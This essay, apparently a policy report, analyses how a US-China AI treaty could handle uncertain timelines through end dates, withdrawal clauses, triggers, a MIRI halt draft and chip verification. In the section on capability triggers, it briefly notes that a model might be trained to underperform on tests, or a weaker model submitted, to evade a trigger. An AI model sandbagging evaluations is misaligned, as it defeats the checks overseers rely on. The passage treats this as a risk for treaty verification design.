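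Trade negotiations have so far determined when Trump and Xi discuss AI. AI was one item at their summits, which were mainly about tariffs, farm goods and minerals. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to deal with the truce and the delayed tariff cuts. A new Congress takes office in January after Republican losses in the midterm elections, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

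That timetable makes it possible to test the explanations. If the two governments began talking because they feared AI, the dialogue and the incident channel should continue even if the truce collapses. If they began talking because their leaders were on good terms, a trade war would probably end both the dialogue and the channel, however soon either government expects transformative AI.

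## How can an agreement be written for an unknown date?

A trade war could end the AI dialogue between the United States and China because no treaty sets how long it lasts or how either government may leave it. To write a more durable agreement, they would have to choose terms without knowing whether transformative AI is three or thirty years away. Treaty drafters have faced similar uncertainty about prices, pollution and rival armies. They usually limit how long the treaty lasts, or give members ways to change the terms or leave.

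### How treaties allow for surprises

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Barbara Koremenos, 2019) uses a random sample of 234 agreements that governments concluded between 1925 and 2004. More than half have an end date. In her book *The Continent of International Law*, the share is over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. The book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) reports that 70% of the agreements allow members to withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its duties without leaving. Only 13 of the 234 have none of these provisions.

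Koremenos argues that an end date often makes a promise more believable when conditions are hard to predict. One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected theirs to grow. They could all accept a temporary division because they would later renegotiate it. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

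For example, suppose a deal is worth 10 a year to two states together, and each could get 4 a year without it. One state will get 7 and the other 3, but nobody knows which. Both sign because each expects 5 on average. Once the state getting 3 finds out, it would do better to leave and get 4. If the deal expires and the two renegotiate, any division that gives each at least 4 will keep both in.

Bowen, Lammert and Levkun's *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models agreements that either party can leave at any moment. Such agreements can last too long or end too early. Vague terms make them last longer, because the parties take longer to learn which of them is losing. Either side could likewise lose from a cap on AI training, which might preserve the American lead or give China time to catch up through better algorithms.

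*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds that the states in its sample use end dates more when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less when end dates are burdensome. This finding is good evidence of what states choose, but weaker evidence that their choice makes cooperation last.

Renegotiation also helps only if the parties have learned something. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) finds that renegotiation is worth less when results vary a lot by chance. This could be a serious problem for AI agreements. If five years passed under a cap without a disaster, governments would not know whether the cap had prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

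Each type of clause protects members against a different surprise, and each gives them a different way to weaken the agreement.

| Clause | What it protects a member against | How it can weaken the promise |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Being stuck with terms that turn out badly | Members prepare to race as the date approaches |
| Renegotiation | Terms that new facts have made obsolete | Members reopen disputes they had settled |
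| Withdrawal | Other members leaving, or a new threat from outside | A member leaves when the others most need it to stay |
| Escape clause | A temporary emergency | A member claims an emergency for convenience |

Drafters can reduce these weaknesses by making it slower or more expensive to leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) suggests that long notice periods attract members because they protect members from one another's sudden exit. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws.

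Some states will accept such barriers to exit less readily than others. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting them, since it could otherwise use its strength to get better terms later. If China expects to overtake the United States, it might want easy exit from an AI treaty, or payment for giving it up. Yet barriers to exit would make a rising state's promises believable to a declining one.

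### A fixed term with review

Finke looked for guidance in eight earlier agreements, including START I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specifies criteria that would end the whole treaty. Most set out how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Drafters of an AI cap therefore have few models for a clause that lifts the cap once AI is safe enough.

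Finke recommends leaving that clause for later. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for raising it. These would have to deal with AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

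This design would cover an early arrival well because the limits would apply from the start. A later arrival is harder to cover because, after the seven years, protection would depend on the members having accepted the new conditions. If the cap did not delay transformative AI, the chance of transformative AI arriving after the seven years would be 30% with a median arrival time of four years and 78% with a median of twenty. A cap that did delay it would raise both figures.

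A member that wanted the cap to end would also be in a strong position, since it could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait. Companies would probably expect this, and Finke warns that developers confident that a fixed term would not be renewed could use the time to prepare for a faster race afterwards. The threat of retaliation would also weaken towards the end of the term, as it does in repeated games with a known last round.

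If governments signed because they wrongly thought the danger was close, a fixed term would limit the loss to five or seven years.

### A framework with later protocols

The ozone negotiators first agreed to cooperate on research and added limits in a separate protocol two and a half years later. An AI framework could similarly begin with common definitions and a body that tracks chips. Governments would lose little if the danger turned out to be remote, and they could choose what to limit once they knew more.

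But the limits might come too late. If a protocol followed after the same two and a half years, the chance that transformative AI had already arrived would be 35% if the median forecast for its arrival were four years away, and 8% if it were twenty. Finke makes a similar point, noting that ozone loss was slow and roughly steady while AI progress is fast and accelerating. His proposal therefore reverses the ozone sequence by setting the limits first and leaving only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

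Governments may also learn less than they hope from a framework that sets no limits. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that states reopen investment treaties when they learn new information about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. Governments that had committed only to research would learn about AI, but not how inspections work or what they give up under a cap.

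### Limits that wait for a trigger

A third design would set the limits in advance but apply them only when AI reached a measured capability or caused a serious incident. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed such a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. Developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

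If transformative AI is decades away, a trigger places very little burden on governments in the meantime. A government that doubts short timelines may also be more willing to sign, as with the conditional cap described earlier.

Early arrival is the difficult case, because measuring and responding both take time. Suppose experts need three months to confirm that AI has crossed the agreed threshold, and governments need another four to bring large data centres under control. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will more than triple during those seven months. If the danger begins with tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, the treaty would have to trigger when AI can complete tasks that take about 48 hours.

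That calculation assumes that someone knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. They also want AI development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because governments would then have to control how people use the system as well as what developers train, which would require more intrusive checks.

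Tests can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of new models have crossed the line, and the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the model is dangerous or not. The test will then raise the alarm for 18% of models, and half of those alarms will be false. If the treaty required two independent tests to both raise the alarm, only a tenth of the alarms would be false, but the tests would miss almost a fifth of the dangerous models.

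Governments and companies would also have reasons to influence the test result. A developer might train its model to do badly, or submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could show whether the tested model is the one a company uses, without revealing the model's contents. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government, and they consider the science of AI testing still immature.

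Incidents are easier to observe but harder to define. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. A treaty triggered by any such incident would almost always be in force, while one triggered only by a catastrophe might take effect too late. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep AI restricted could cause incidents on purpose. Someone who wanted to avoid restrictions could blame an incident on a user instead of the AI system.

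### An immediate halt

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft agreement described earlier, which Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It would have no end date.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, whose decisions would need both countries' votes. Other states would join the coalition and might later gain seats on the council. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the two powers alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would also need Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, but Taiwan's status would complicate its membership. They suggest that Taiwan accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

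The draft sets a general ceiling of 10^24 operations and a lower limit of 10^23 on further training of existing models. The lower limit matters because many of those models are already public, and nobody could recall them. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips follows from the general ceiling, since a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

Verification would start with the largest data centres, covering every cluster of more than 10,000 high-end chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest could take two years to find, although the treaty text gives states only 120 days to locate and consolidate all clusters. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on site for any training run between the draft's lower and upper thresholds.

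Either government could also ask to inspect a suspicious site. The host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed unanimously. Since both governments would sit on the council, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this with independent American and Chinese intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

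Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept such terms. Under them, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Everyone would miss some benefits of more capable AI. The powers the draft grants to monitor chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though Scher and colleagues expect an uncontrolled race to be worse in this respect.

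A halt could also lock in a limit on computing power that becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling three years from now would produce a system that takes 27 times as much computing power to train today. If the draft's restrictions on algorithm research failed to prevent this, the ceiling would have to come down. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately, but only for thirty days. Any longer change would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

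### If the date is wrong

The table compares the four designs in three cases.

| Design | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 20 years | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year term | Limits apply in time | Limits may have lapsed long before | Limits end after five to seven years |
| Framework, with limits after 2.5 years | Limits apply with six months to spare | Plenty of time to write and revise limits | Little loss if governments see the mistake before adding limits |
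| Trigger | Limits apply only if the test gives early enough warning | No limits for most of the wait | Limits apply until members agree that the alarm was false |
| Immediate halt | Limits apply in time | Twenty years of limits before the danger | Limits stay until both powers agree to lift them |

No design works well in every case. A government that is sure transformative AI is near should prefer a halt or a fixed term, and one that is sure it is distant should prefer a framework or a trigger. Two governments that disagree could combine designs, for instance by starting with a loose cap and tightening it if AI reaches an agreed capability.

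Governments would also have to decide what happens when they can't agree. Under Finke's plan, the cap can end unless the members agree to keep it, which helps the government that wants to race. The MIRI draft instead helps the more cautious government, because the halt continues unless both powers agree to lift it. The default determines what each side gets if later talks fail, so governments may bargain as hard over this clause as over the cap.

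### Leaving at the worst moment

An AI treaty would probably let members withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened their supreme interests, as many arms treaties do. A sudden advance in AI would surely qualify, so members could leave just when the treaty was most useful. Finke describes two withdrawals under such clauses. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal, and the United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002.

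Finke would still include a withdrawal clause, with four months' notice, in case a state outside the agreement began to catch up. He imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it was finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out.

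Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. In a sample of 86 agreements, about seven in ten had longer ones. Whether four months is short enough depends on how quickly members notice a threat. If they discovered the building work two months late, the outsider could start training two months before they were free to respond. Finke adds that faster construction would require a shorter period, while reliable tracking of the outsider's chips might allow a longer one.

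Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice because they worry about a different danger, that a member will leave in order to race. Under that rule, Finke's outsider would have had a working data centre for eight months before the member was free of the agreement. The MIRI draft would instead have the coalition stop the outsider, first through sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotage or military force.

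A state leaving the MIRI agreement would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the other members could still act against it afterwards. These terms might deter a small country, but they are much less believable for the United States or China, because a government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to surrender the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each government would then have to trust its rival not to use the switch first.

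### What governments can prepare now

Governments could do much of the preparation before they are willing to sign a strict agreement. Scher and Thiergart list work that has to start early, including secure processors, data centres that rival governments both trust, a record of where AI chips are, and better protection against the theft of AI models.

One promising method limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. They could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit the chips but would not need to see any company's code.

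The time saved could be considerable. Suppose a strict agreement needs two years of verification work followed by three years of talks. The table shows the chance of finishing the agreement before transformative AI arrives, assuming a constant hazard rate for its arrival.

| What is ready when governments decide to negotiate | Time still needed | Median of 4 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
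| Nothing | 5 years | 42% | 84% |
| Verification methods | 3 years | 59% | 90% |
| Verification methods and most of the text | 1 year | 84% | 97% |

The last row is optimistic. New START was about that quick partly because it adapted rules both governments had already tested, and a text from a research institute has no such history. Scher and colleagues describe many of their own numbers as best guesses that need further study. Their draft could help negotiators see which questions they have to settle, but the negotiators would still have to resolve the dispute over who gives up what.

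Chip tracking may save more time, because the MIRI timetable depends on it. Governments could monitor the largest clusters on the first day only if they already knew where those clusters were. Finding them would be especially hard in China, where Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and a million high-end chips. Possibly neither government has a full record of these chips.

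Even preparation can cause suspicion, because a list of a country's data centres would help inspectors but could also help a rival choose what to sabotage. Governments might therefore start by counting their own chips and keep the results secret until they agree on terms. Scher and colleagues also suggest that early transparency measures between the United States and China could build up to a full agreement. The two governments might first renounce AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together.

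None of this work would limit AI development, so a government would lose little by doing it if transformative AI turned out to be decades away. Scher and Thiergart add that many of the same methods would help governments regulate AI companies at home, even if no treaty followed.
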